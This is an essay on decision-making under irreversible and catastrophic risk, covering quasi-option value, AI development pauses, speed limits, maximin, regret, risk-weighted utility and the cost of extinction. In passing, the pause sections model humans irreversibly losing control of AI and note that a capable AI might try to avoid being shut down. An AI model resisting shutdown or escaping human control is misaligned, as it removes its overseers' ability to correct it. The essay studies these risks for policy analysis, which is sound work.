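Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. A developer who leaves wilderness alone this year can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. Building therefore gives up the chance to use whatever people later learn about the land's worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, called the value of this chance quasi-option value, and Claude Henry published a similar idea the same year. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by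 delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a technology could run for two periods. If it is safe, it yields 10 in each. If it is unsafe, it yields nothing and causes a single loss of 200 as soon as anyone uses it. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Starting now is worth

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9

If the owner waits one period and learns whether the technology is safe, they will use it only if it is, and only for the one remaining period. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so it is better than starting now, even though starting now has a positive expected value. If the loss were only 100, starting now would be better, because it would be worth 14 and waiting would still be worth 9.5.

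The case for waiting in this example depends on the loss being irreversible and on how much the owner learns. If the harm built up slowly and the owner could avoid it by stopping after one period, starting now would be worth 19. If the loss were an irreversible 200 but study caught only 90 per cent of unsafe technologies, waiting would be worth 8.5, which is less than starting now.

Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the advantage of waiting over starting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found this mistake in an article by the economist A. M. Freeman. They define quasi-option value as the difference that the prospect of learning makes to someone who waits:

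quasi-option value = value of waiting with the information − value of waiting without it

| | Loss of 200 | Loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 9 | 14 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 4.5 |
| Quasi-option value | 9.5 | 5 |
| Advantage of waiting and learning over starting now | 0.5 | −4.5 |

(With a loss of 200, an owner who waited and learned nothing would never start, because one period's benefit wouldn't justify the risk.)

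The quasi-option value is positive in both columns, but waiting is better in only one of them. As Fisher and Hanemann point out, Arrow and Fisher did not claim that irreversible acts are always wrong. Quasi-option value requires no decision rule beyond expected value. It corrects an analysis that treats today's beliefs as final even though the owner can decide again later with better information.

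A live test is irreversible in the same way, since nobody can undo the harm it causes. In the base case, testing now is worth 0.394. Suppose that harmless study during a delay would find half of all faults, and that the live test would then be as good as usual at finding the rest. Waiting would be worth 0.692 if the delay itself caused no loss, so the owner should wait if the loss from delay is less than about 30 per cent of the benefit. With a test hazard of 0.10, testing now would lose 0.461, but testing after the same study would be worth 0.264. Waiting would then be better than shelving if the loss from delay were less than about 27 per cent of the benefit.

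### Knowledge that comes with time

One period of study rarely settles a question. Suppose the possible loss is 2,000 and the technology could run for ten periods in all. If it is unsafe, each period of study has a 50 per cent chance of revealing this. Each period of waiting then gives up a tenth of the benefit but halves the chance that a danger remains undetected.

| Periods of study before starting | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Total |
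|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 100 | −5 |
| 1 | 85.5 | 50 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 76 | 25 | 51 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 12.5 | 54 |
| 4 | 57 | 6.25 | 50.75 |

The best plan is to study for three periods and start if nothing bad has turned up. Waiting another period is worthwhile as long as the expected loss it avoids is greater than the benefit it gives up. A fourth period would avoid an expected loss of 6.25 but give up a benefit of 9.5.

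Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology, such as generative AI, that could spread through a whole economy. The technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it arrives if it is. While nothing happens, people become more confident, and μ falls at the rate

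λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and such a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. Half of the sectors using the technology could not stop using it after a disaster, and the damage in those sectors would be one to five times their output. The best policy introduces the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

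That figure is for a technology that adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is slower for the more useful technology partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay at the start matters less.

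The result depends on people learning at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that people might learn something from early use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. The disaster they model is also milder than a catastrophe in the strict sense, because the economy survives it and some sectors return to the old technology.

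### Knowledge that comes only from use

Sometimes people can't learn about an activity without doing it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California. Someone has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of local plants without developing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought that uncertainty about environmental harm was usually the kind that research could resolve.

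If the only way to learn whether a technology is safe is to use it, there may be no reason to wait. In the two-period example with a loss of 200, an owner who waits will then learn nothing, so waiting is worth 0 and starting now is worth 9. Starting now becomes the better choice, even though the technology is as dangerous as before.

The choice also depends on how much the technology must be used to reveal the truth. Suppose that running it at a tenth of its full scale for one period would be enough, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible loss. Doing this first is worth 9.45, almost as much as knowing the truth from the start. Like a staged test, a small trial works only if it reveals the danger and limits the loss.

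Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that learning from use can be a reason to hurry. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the share of full adoption in the first period. Let b be the benefit of full use for one period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can abandon the technology later, adopting it fully at once is worth

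b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The last term is the benefit of continuing to use the technology if it proves harmless. Suppose b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 1. Using the technology for a single period makes sense only if the probability of harm is below 20 per cent. If the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and use can continue if it is not, the limit rises to 33 per cent.

The answer is different if society can't abandon the technology after adopting it. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, adopting it everywhere in the first period and waiting during that period are both worth 0. Adopting half of it is worth 0.2, because society then has a good chance of discovering the harm while there is still something left to protect. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, it is best not to start at all, although the technology would still be worth trying if society could abandon it later.

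Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which leave people able to respond. His argument for speed does not apply to a danger that people can discover only through a catastrophe, because nobody could use the knowledge afterwards.

### A speed limit that adapts

People probably learn about most technologies both by waiting and by doing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two, and says that earlier models included only one or the other. The distinction isn't always sharp. Koh and Sanguanmoo class *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) as a model of learning by doing, but Gans says that the "beta testing" in it doesn't require anyone to adopt the technology. A developer's tests before release could fit either description, since the public isn't using the system yet but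 the developer has to build and run it.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it down again. Both use and the passage of time provide information, and the two can interact, for example when a side effect appears only some time after people start using the technology. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, perhaps because it would suffer less of the harm or keep more of the gain.

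The regulator works out how quickly she would scale up the technology if the decision were hers, using what she knows at each date, and forbids the firm to go further. This cap is an adaptive speed limit, since new evidence can change how far it rises, and the firm is free to stay below it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other system of limits or taxes gives the regulator a better guaranteed result, whatever the firm learns and however much it likes risk. If the firm has no extra information and goes up to the cap, the regulator gets what she would have achieved by controlling the technology herself. If the firm chooses to go slower, its reason for caution is strong enough to persuade a risk-lover, so it is good enough for the rest of society as well.

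The second theorem shows that, if the technology has only finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy among those with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This is useful because a firm might otherwise change its behaviour now to influence the rules it will face later.

Neither theorem determines what speed is safe. The cap comes from the regulator's own beliefs about the danger, so if those beliefs are badly wrong, she will set a bad cap. If she thinks immediate full use is best, the cap won't slow anyone down. The guarantee concerns the worst case, and another policy might do better in more likely cases. The model has a single firm and a regulator who can enforce the limit perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor them.

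In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems seemed premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. This is a judgement in hindsight, as they acknowledge, and a good outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking.

### When a pause lowers the risk

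Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development during which safety research continues. The pause temporarily removes the danger of developing a stronger system, but not the danger of operating the current one.

The model measures danger as a hazard, which accumulates over time. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Let A be the hazard still ahead if development continues, w the monthly hazard of standing still, and m the monthly rate at which safety research during the pause adds protection. A pause lowers the risk if

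mA > w

A month of research removes roughly a fraction m of all the hazard still to come, but it also means one more month with the current system. A pause of t months reduces the hazard ahead by A(1 − e^(−mt)) and adds w(1 − e^(−mt))/m during the pause. Both amounts contain the factor 1 − e^(−mt), so whether waiting is better doesn't depend on how long the pause lasts.

Gan applies this to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the scenario, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. The chance of a catastrophe during that time, meaning that humans irreversibly lose control, is 75 per cent, which corresponds to a hazard of about 1.386. If the developer stops development for 12 months at the start and uses the freed computing power for safety research, m is about 0.186, while w is only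 0.00235.

| | Calculation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| During the pause | 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−2.23)) / 0.186 | 0.011 |
| After the pause | 1.386 × e^(−2.23) | 0.149 |
| Total | | 0.160 |

A total hazard of 0.160 means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the pause lowers the probability by 60 percentage points.

This result depends mostly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the productivity figure so that a year's pause with the usual amount of safety research would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, the level the AI Futures Project judged a strict safety regime could achieve. The scenario therefore isn't independent evidence that a pause would work. If safety research were half as productive, and the risk without a pause were still 75 per cent, the scenario's pause would leave a risk of about 38 per cent. With a tenth of the productivity, it would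 leave about 68 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that everything researchers learn from the early system protects people equally well from the later ones. If half of that protection is lost, the pause lowers the risk by about 44 points instead of 60. The calculation further assumes that the developer goes through the remaining stages no faster than originally planned, even though its computing power kept growing during the pause, and that the danger ends when development does. The model excludes rivals who don't wait.

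### The case against delay

The most obvious objection to waiting is that people go without the technology's benefits. The longer the technology would be useful, the smaller the share lost to a delay. A one-period delay loses half the benefit in the two-period example but only a tenth in the ten-period one. However, someone who needs the technology during the delay may lose its benefit permanently. Gan looks for the cheapest way to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling with a period of safety research followed by development at the original pace. Customers would lose about 4 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but about half the value over the first two years.

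Even the prospect of regulation can discourage useful work. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a legal change threatened to extend manufacturers' liability.

Delay also leaves people exposed to other hazards. Suppose the technology in the two-period example would, if safe, remove another danger that could also cause a loss of 200. Waiting was better by only 0.5, so starting now would be better if the chance of that loss were above about 1 in 380 per period. If waiting had a larger advantage, the chance would have to be higher, but an owner who counts only the risks of acting will wait too often.

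The other hazard may be an earlier version of the same technology. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the start is attractive because the system already running is still fairly safe. By month 17 of 18, a pause raises the risk even if all the computing power for development goes to safety research, because the future danger that research could still prevent is smaller than the danger from the system already running.

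A regulator could try to avoid this problem by limiting the monthly hazard and letting development take as long as necessary. In the same scenario, this delays development by a year if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In the slower case, when the risk at full speed is again 75 per cent, the limit raises the total risk by 20 percentage points, because the lower monthly hazard continues for many more months.

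Computing power also builds up during a pause, so development may go faster afterwards. This could help, because the developer would spend less time with each dangerous system. Gan finds that, for this reason, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by about 5 points even if safety research achieved nothing. This assumes that going faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the faster development could cancel the gain or increase the risk.

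Finally, some safety research may need stronger systems to study. Until a highly capable AI system exists, nobody can observe how it would try to avoid being shut down. If research on weak systems taught people nothing about strong ones, an early pause for research would waste time.

Gan examines less extreme versions of this. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the course of development, pausing at the start is still best. If half of the early protection is also lost during that time, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, which lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. On these assumptions, the need for stronger systems is a reason to delay the pause but hardly to skip it.

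A later pause also means reaching a higher hazard before stopping. Under the same assumptions, a 12-month pause keeps the monthly hazard from ever exceeding 0.15 only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it began earlier, the research would not provide enough protection for the final systems, and if it began later, the hazard would already have exceeded the limit.

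## Should an extreme loss override expected value?

Staging, isolating or postponing a live test can raise its expected value, but some people doubt that expected value should guide the decision when the possible loss is extreme. In the base case, testing has an expected value of 0.394 and shelving has an expected value of 0. An owner who tests the mechanism and relies on it after a pass also accepts about a 1 in 1,700 chance of catastrophe, mostly from faults that the test misses.

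| What happens | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is sound and brings its benefit | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| The test reveals a fault and the owner shelves the mechanism | 0.009405 | −0.001 |
| The test misses a fault and the mechanism fails in use | 0.000495 | −1,000.001 |
| The test itself causes the catastrophe | 0.0001 | −1,000.001 |

Someone could accept every number in this table and still refuse the gamble, because the benefit is modest and the catastrophe would be irreversible. Three other decision rules support that refusal.

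| | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely untested | −9.010 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −18.920 |
| Test | 0.394 | −1,000.001 | 1,000.001 | −0.211 |
| Shelve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means shelving, which can't turn out worse than 0. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the owner would have to shelve the mechanism even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion.

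Ignoring probabilities makes more sense when nobody can estimate them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses situations in which people know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. In an example he takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings you either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You might reasonably choose A if you knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million, but if you had no idea of the chance, B looks like the only sane choice.

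The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner builds a precautionary principle on these three conditions and adds that the threat must be realistic.

A catastrophe clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. The base case gives probabilities, but an owner who had made them up would be in the situation Rawls describes, where the probabilities aren't known. The condition about gains is harder to meet and depends on what B stands for. People can give up slightly cheaper software without much regret, but not cures for common diseases.

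People also usually know something about the probabilities, even if they can't settle on a single figure. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth having anywhere in that range. The same reasoning works in the base case. Testing is the best of the three options when the chance of a fault is between about 1 in 940,000 and 1 in 61, so an owner who is sure only that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 can choose the test. If the owner's range extended to 1 in 20, this method would not settle the choice, and the owner would need another rule.

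In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows exceptions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but then ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also recommend eliminating them.

### Choosing by regret

An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, one chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Shelving a sound mechanism forgoes a benefit of 1, while testing a faulty one may lead to a loss of 1,000.001 that shelving would have avoided entirely. Under this rule, the owner should therefore shelve the mechanism.

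Unlike maximin, this rule takes account of the benefits that the owner gives up. However, both rules ignore probabilities, and in the base case they agree because the loss is so much larger than the benefit.

Minimax regret is more interesting when no option is safe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies it to an AI developer that divides its computing power between making its models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent, and Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, as in the scenario for a pause. A regulator can impose a different split, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long each advance is delayed.

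The regulator has to choose before knowing how well safety research works. Gan sets out 13 possibilities and compares 11,804 fixed splits under each. A split's regret under a given possibility is how much its chance of catastrophe exceeds that of the best permitted split under that possibility. Suppose customers may lose 11.5 per cent of their services during the dangerous period, and can later use the computing power that capability research no longer needs. The split with the smallest worst-case regret then gives 50 per cent to capability research, 14.5 to safety and 35.5 to customers. The table shows its results, in per cent, for five of the 13 possibilities.

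| What turns out to be true | Risk at full speed | Risk with the chosen split | Risk with the best split | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research works as expected | 75.00 | 58.05 | 58.05 | 0.00 |
| It is a quarter as productive | 97.92 | 96.75 | 96.75 | 0.00 |
| It also speeds up capability | 75.00 | 58.68 | 53.24 | 5.44 |
| It also speeds up capability, and benefits from growing computing power | 59.22 | 36.18 | 30.28 | 5.90 |
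| It works as expected, but the danger continues after development ends | 99.98 | 99.25 | 99.25 | 0.00 |

The largest regret, 5.90 percentage points, arises when safety research also speeds up capability. Customers then lose less than the regulator feared, and a regulator who had known this could have chosen more safety research. If customers can't use the freed computing power later, the split under the rule changes to 41 per cent for capability research, 14 for safety and 45 for customers.

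A choice that carries little regret can still carry a high risk. In the last row, the regulator has nothing to regret because no permitted split would have done noticeably better, but catastrophe is still almost certain. The result also depends on how one measures regret. The chosen split raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that row from about 0.02 to 0.75 per cent, which is a large relative improvement but less than one percentage point. Gan warns that measuring regret by hazard instead of probability could change the ranking. Maximin would lead to the same split here, since the last row is the worst of the 13 and no other split does better there.

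### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a decision rule that keeps the probabilities but lets people give more weight to the worse outcomes. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) illustrates it with a choice between a dull, secure job and a risky start-up. The job has a utility of 4, which includes everything the person cares about. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7, which averages 4.01. Expected utility theory therefore requires the person to join the start-up. Buchak thinks preferring the job can be rational, because someone may reasonably care more about how badly things could go than about how well.

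Her calculation begins with the worst outcome, since the person is sure to get at least that. It then adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and P₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) describes the theory as one in which an outcome's weight depends partly on the probability of getting something strictly better. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², uncertain improvements count for less. The start-up is then worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, and the job is better.

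With the same function, the base-case test is worth slightly less than shelving:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome, a catastrophe | | −1,000.0010 |
| Improvement from avoiding the catastrophe | 0.999405² × 1,000 | 998.8104 |
| Further improvement from a sound mechanism | 0.99² × 1 | 0.9801 |
| Total | | −0.2105 |

Squaring roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of the worst outcome. If that chance is ε, its weight is 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 2ε. Someone with this attitude to risk therefore behaves much like someone who maximises expected value but thinks the catastrophe is twice as bad. She would run the test if the loss were below about 823, whereas someone maximising expected value would run it if the loss were below about 1,662. If she were only a little less cautious, with r(x) = x¹·⁵, she would change her mind, because the test would be worth about 0.09.

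Good's theorem no longer holds under Buchak's theory, a drawback that matters especially for tests. Suppose a mechanism has only a 50 per cent chance of working, a free, harmless test would catch 99.96 per cent of faulty ones, and the benefit and loss are as before. After a pass, relying on the mechanism has a risk-weighted value of about 0.20, so the owner would rely on it. After a failure, she would shelve it, which has a value of 0. Neither result could leave her worse off by her own standards. Yet before the test, the plan to rely on the mechanism only if it passes has a risk-weighted value of −0.15, because a benefit that she has only a 50 per cent chance of getting counts for a quarter of its value. If she knows she would follow that plan, she prefers not to run the test.

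Critics can take this as a sign that the rule is irrational, since the information is free and nobody would misuse it. Buchak considers the objection that people who follow her theory will sometimes accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, and argues that none of the arguments for expected utility as the only rational rule succeeds. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* accepts a related consequence, that if her kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about accurate beliefs.

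The theory also describes one person's attitude to risk, but a catastrophe may affect many people whose attitudes differ. An owner who would happily join the start-up has no obvious right to apply their own r to decisions about everyone else's survival.

### Precaution and ruin

Regulators face a similar debate over the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, defends two limited versions of the principle. When harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, for much the same reason that quasi-option value can justify waiting. When a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take special precautions against the worst case.

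Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three grounds for precautions against catastrophic harm. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And a danger with an unknown probability differs from one with a known probability. The first two are reasons to apply expected value more carefully, and only the third is a reason to consider replacing it.

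Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, go further, but for a narrower class of dangers. They would leave ordinary, local harm to cost-benefit analysis and keep the precautionary principle for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction. Whoever proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin must then show with near-certainty that it is safe. (On this basis they call for severe limits on genetically modified organisms, but regard the possible harm from nuclear energy as more limited and better understood.)

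Their best argument concerns repetition. A gambler who takes a tiny chance of losing everything, survives, and then takes the same chance again will eventually go broke. Each gamble looks reasonable alone, but the reasoning that justifies one also justifies the next. If the chance of ruin is ε each time and the gambles are independent, the chance of ruin after n of them is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each project runs the base-case test and relies on the mechanism after a pass, this comes to about 6 per cent after 100 projects and 45 per cent after 1,000. It exceeds 50 per cent after about 1,165.

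Someone who maximises expected value can agree with all of this and still go ahead. If owners kept starting such projects until a catastrophe stopped them, there would be about 1,681 projects on average, with total benefits of about 1,662, net of running costs, against a loss of 1,000. The series is therefore worth about 662 more than doing nothing, even though it is certain to end in ruin. That figure already allows for the later projects that the catastrophe would prevent. Taleb and colleagues would conclude only that cost-benefit analysis has no place here, since it can favour certain ruin. Rejecting their view requires accepting that enough ordinary benefits can make up for the end of everything.

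Repetition doesn't always lead to ruin, though, if the risks shrink fast enough, as with the 10 per cent annual chance that halves every year. An owner who learns from each project may be able to make the next one safer.

Taleb and colleagues also need a way to exempt everyday life, since almost anything could conceivably end in disaster. They treat natural risks as practically zero because the earth has survived three billion years of natural variations, and we would not be here if it hadn't. Tegmark and Bostrom criticised this inference from our own survival in the collider debate.

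### When shelving is dangerous too

Shelving, like waiting, can leave people exposed to other dangers, even though its value of 0 in the model makes it look perfectly safe. For example, shelving a device for deflecting asteroids leaves people without that protection against an impact. Sunstein (2003) made this objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle ("better safe than sorry"). If every option carries some risk of disaster, the principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

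Suppose shelving the mechanism leaves a one-in-a-million chance of another disaster, also with a loss of 1,000, that a sound mechanism would prevent. The expected values hardly change, but the other two rules now lead to strange choices.

| | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely untested | −9.010 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test | 0.394 | −1,000.001 | 1,000.001 |
| Shelve | −0.001 | −1,000 | 1,001 |

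Under maximin, relying on the mechanism untested is now as good as shelving it, and testing is worse than either because running the test reduces the payoff by 0.001. Under minimax regret, the owner should rely on the mechanism untested, even though that option has by far the lowest expected value. Both rules ignore probabilities, so when every option could end in catastrophe, trivial differences decide the choice.

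A more sensible precautionary rule is to choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin. Under this rule, shelving is still better if the background danger is one in a million, but testing is better if the danger is above about 1 in 1,665. For someone with Buchak's weighting r(x) = x², who also counts the benefits, testing becomes better at about 1 in 9,400. These rules give reasonable answers, but they require the probabilities that maximin was meant to do without.

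Lost benefits can raise a similar problem. Sunstein points out that a precaution that eliminates the worst case may also eliminate potential "miracles" and may create uncertain risks of its own. If the probabilities of both a catastrophe and a miracle are unknown, that uncertainty alone doesn't justify ignoring the miracle.

### Infinite losses and tiny probabilities

Taleb and colleagues also argue against cost-benefit analysis on the grounds that ruin is an infinite loss, because the harm lasts for ever. Any chance of ruin then carries an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit could outweigh. In the model, this makes testing worth minus infinity, while shelving is still worth 0.

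But once shelving also carries some chance of the same loss, its expected value is minus infinity too. An option with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe then has the same expected value as one with a 99 per cent chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

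It is also hard to treat losses as infinite but gains as finite, as Taleb and colleagues do. If harm is infinite because it lasts for ever, permanently preventing some other extinction should count as an infinite gain. The calculation would then subtract infinity from infinity, which has no definite answer. One could instead compare the chances of an infinite loss first and consider finite benefits only to break a tie, but then a 10⁻³⁰ reduction in the chance of catastrophe would justify giving up all finite benefits.

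Expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose the probability is 1/2 for a loss of 2, 1/4 for a loss of 4, 1/8 for a loss of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that because we have little data about how bad climate change could be, our probabilities should have a "fat tail", meaning that they fall slowly as the outcomes get worse. If the value of an extra unit of consumption also rises without limit as people approach having nothing, the worst outcomes can dominate the expected loss. Society should then be willing to give up almost all its present consumption to secure a little more after a disaster. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

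Other economists replied that the result depends on its assumptions about extremes. In 2011 William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck both pointed out that the expected loss is finite if there is a limit to how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. It is also finite if the probabilities fall fast enough as the losses grow. In the simple series above, this would happen if each loss were a quarter as likely as the one before, instead of half as likely. Weitzman recognised that a limit would make the answer finite, but thought the answer would then depend heavily on the limit chosen. His theorem is therefore a good reason not to trust a calculation that leaves out the worst cases, but it doesn't show that society should make unlimited sacrifices to avoid them.

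Even finite stakes cause problems for expected value if they are large enough. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die at once.

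One response is to accept every trade, which seems reckless. Another is to refuse at some point, which means turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a very slightly lower chance of winning. The third is to deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before it. Beckstead and Thomas think all three are hard to accept.

The same dilemma applies to losses. Someone who always multiplies probability by loss may have to spend everything on preventing a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a sufficiently large catastrophe. A cut-off avoids this, but anyone who ignores every probability below one in a million would also ignore a thousand separate risks of one in two million, which together amount to about 1 in 2,000. The dilemma doesn't arise in the base case, because 1 in 1,700 is not a tiny probability and a loss of 1,000 is not astronomically large. It would matter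 more in a case like the RHIC collider, where people disputed probabilities of one in a billion or less.

### A finite price for extinction

If an infinite loss is useless for making decisions, L needs a finite value. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies place on a life when they set safety policy. That figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

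At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. (He doesn't claim that this was the right amount.)

The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending achieves. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

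s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With low values for the risk and for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income.

Jones's main example assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million random combinations of assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of output, but it is zero in a third of them. It would also be zero in the main example if the risk were 0.1 per cent.

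The advice differs most here depending on whether the loss is treated as infinite or finite. Taleb and colleagues would have people do everything they can to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, while in Jones's model it can be right to spend nothing on reducing that risk, because the money would achieve too little.

Jones's figures also show how large L is in the base case. If the catastrophe kills everyone and each life is worth $10 million, then L = 1,000 means that B = 1 is a benefit of $10,000 per person. With the probabilities unchanged, the test has a positive expected value if the benefit is more than about $6,000 per person, while someone with the weighting r(x) = x² would require more than about $12,000. Very few new technologies are worth even $6,000 to everyone on earth, so by this measure most would not justify a base-case risk of extinction, even by expected value.

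The $10 million figure may be too low for extinction. It comes from choices about small personal risks, which leave one's family and society intact, and Jones's main example gives no weight to future generations. When he adds a future population as large as the present one, the stakes triple and the best spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output. Tripling L would raise the benefit needed to justify the test to about $18,000 per person by expected value, and about $36,000 with r(x) = x². On the other hand, applying an American value of life to the whole world overstates what people in poorer countries could pay.

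### Values and probabilities

One of these disputes is about values if the two sides would still disagree after agreeing on every probability. Buchak's cautious owner and someone who maximises expected value would still disagree. Given the same four outcomes and the same probabilities, the owner can value the test at −0.21 while the maximiser values it at 0.394, and no experiment could show that either has the wrong attitude to risk. Disputes about how much future generations should count, and about whether benefits can ever make up for ruin, are also about values.

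Whether shelving a safety mechanism leaves people exposed to another disaster and whether repeated projects become safer are both questions about probabilities. The dispute over the dismal theorem is partly about how likely the worst outcomes are and partly about how bad it would be to have almost nothing left.

An owner can follow maximin because they lack reliable probabilities or because of a value judgement. If the lack of probabilities is the only reason, they should stop following it once they have good evidence. An owner who would shelve the mechanism whatever the evidence showed is making a very demanding value judgement.

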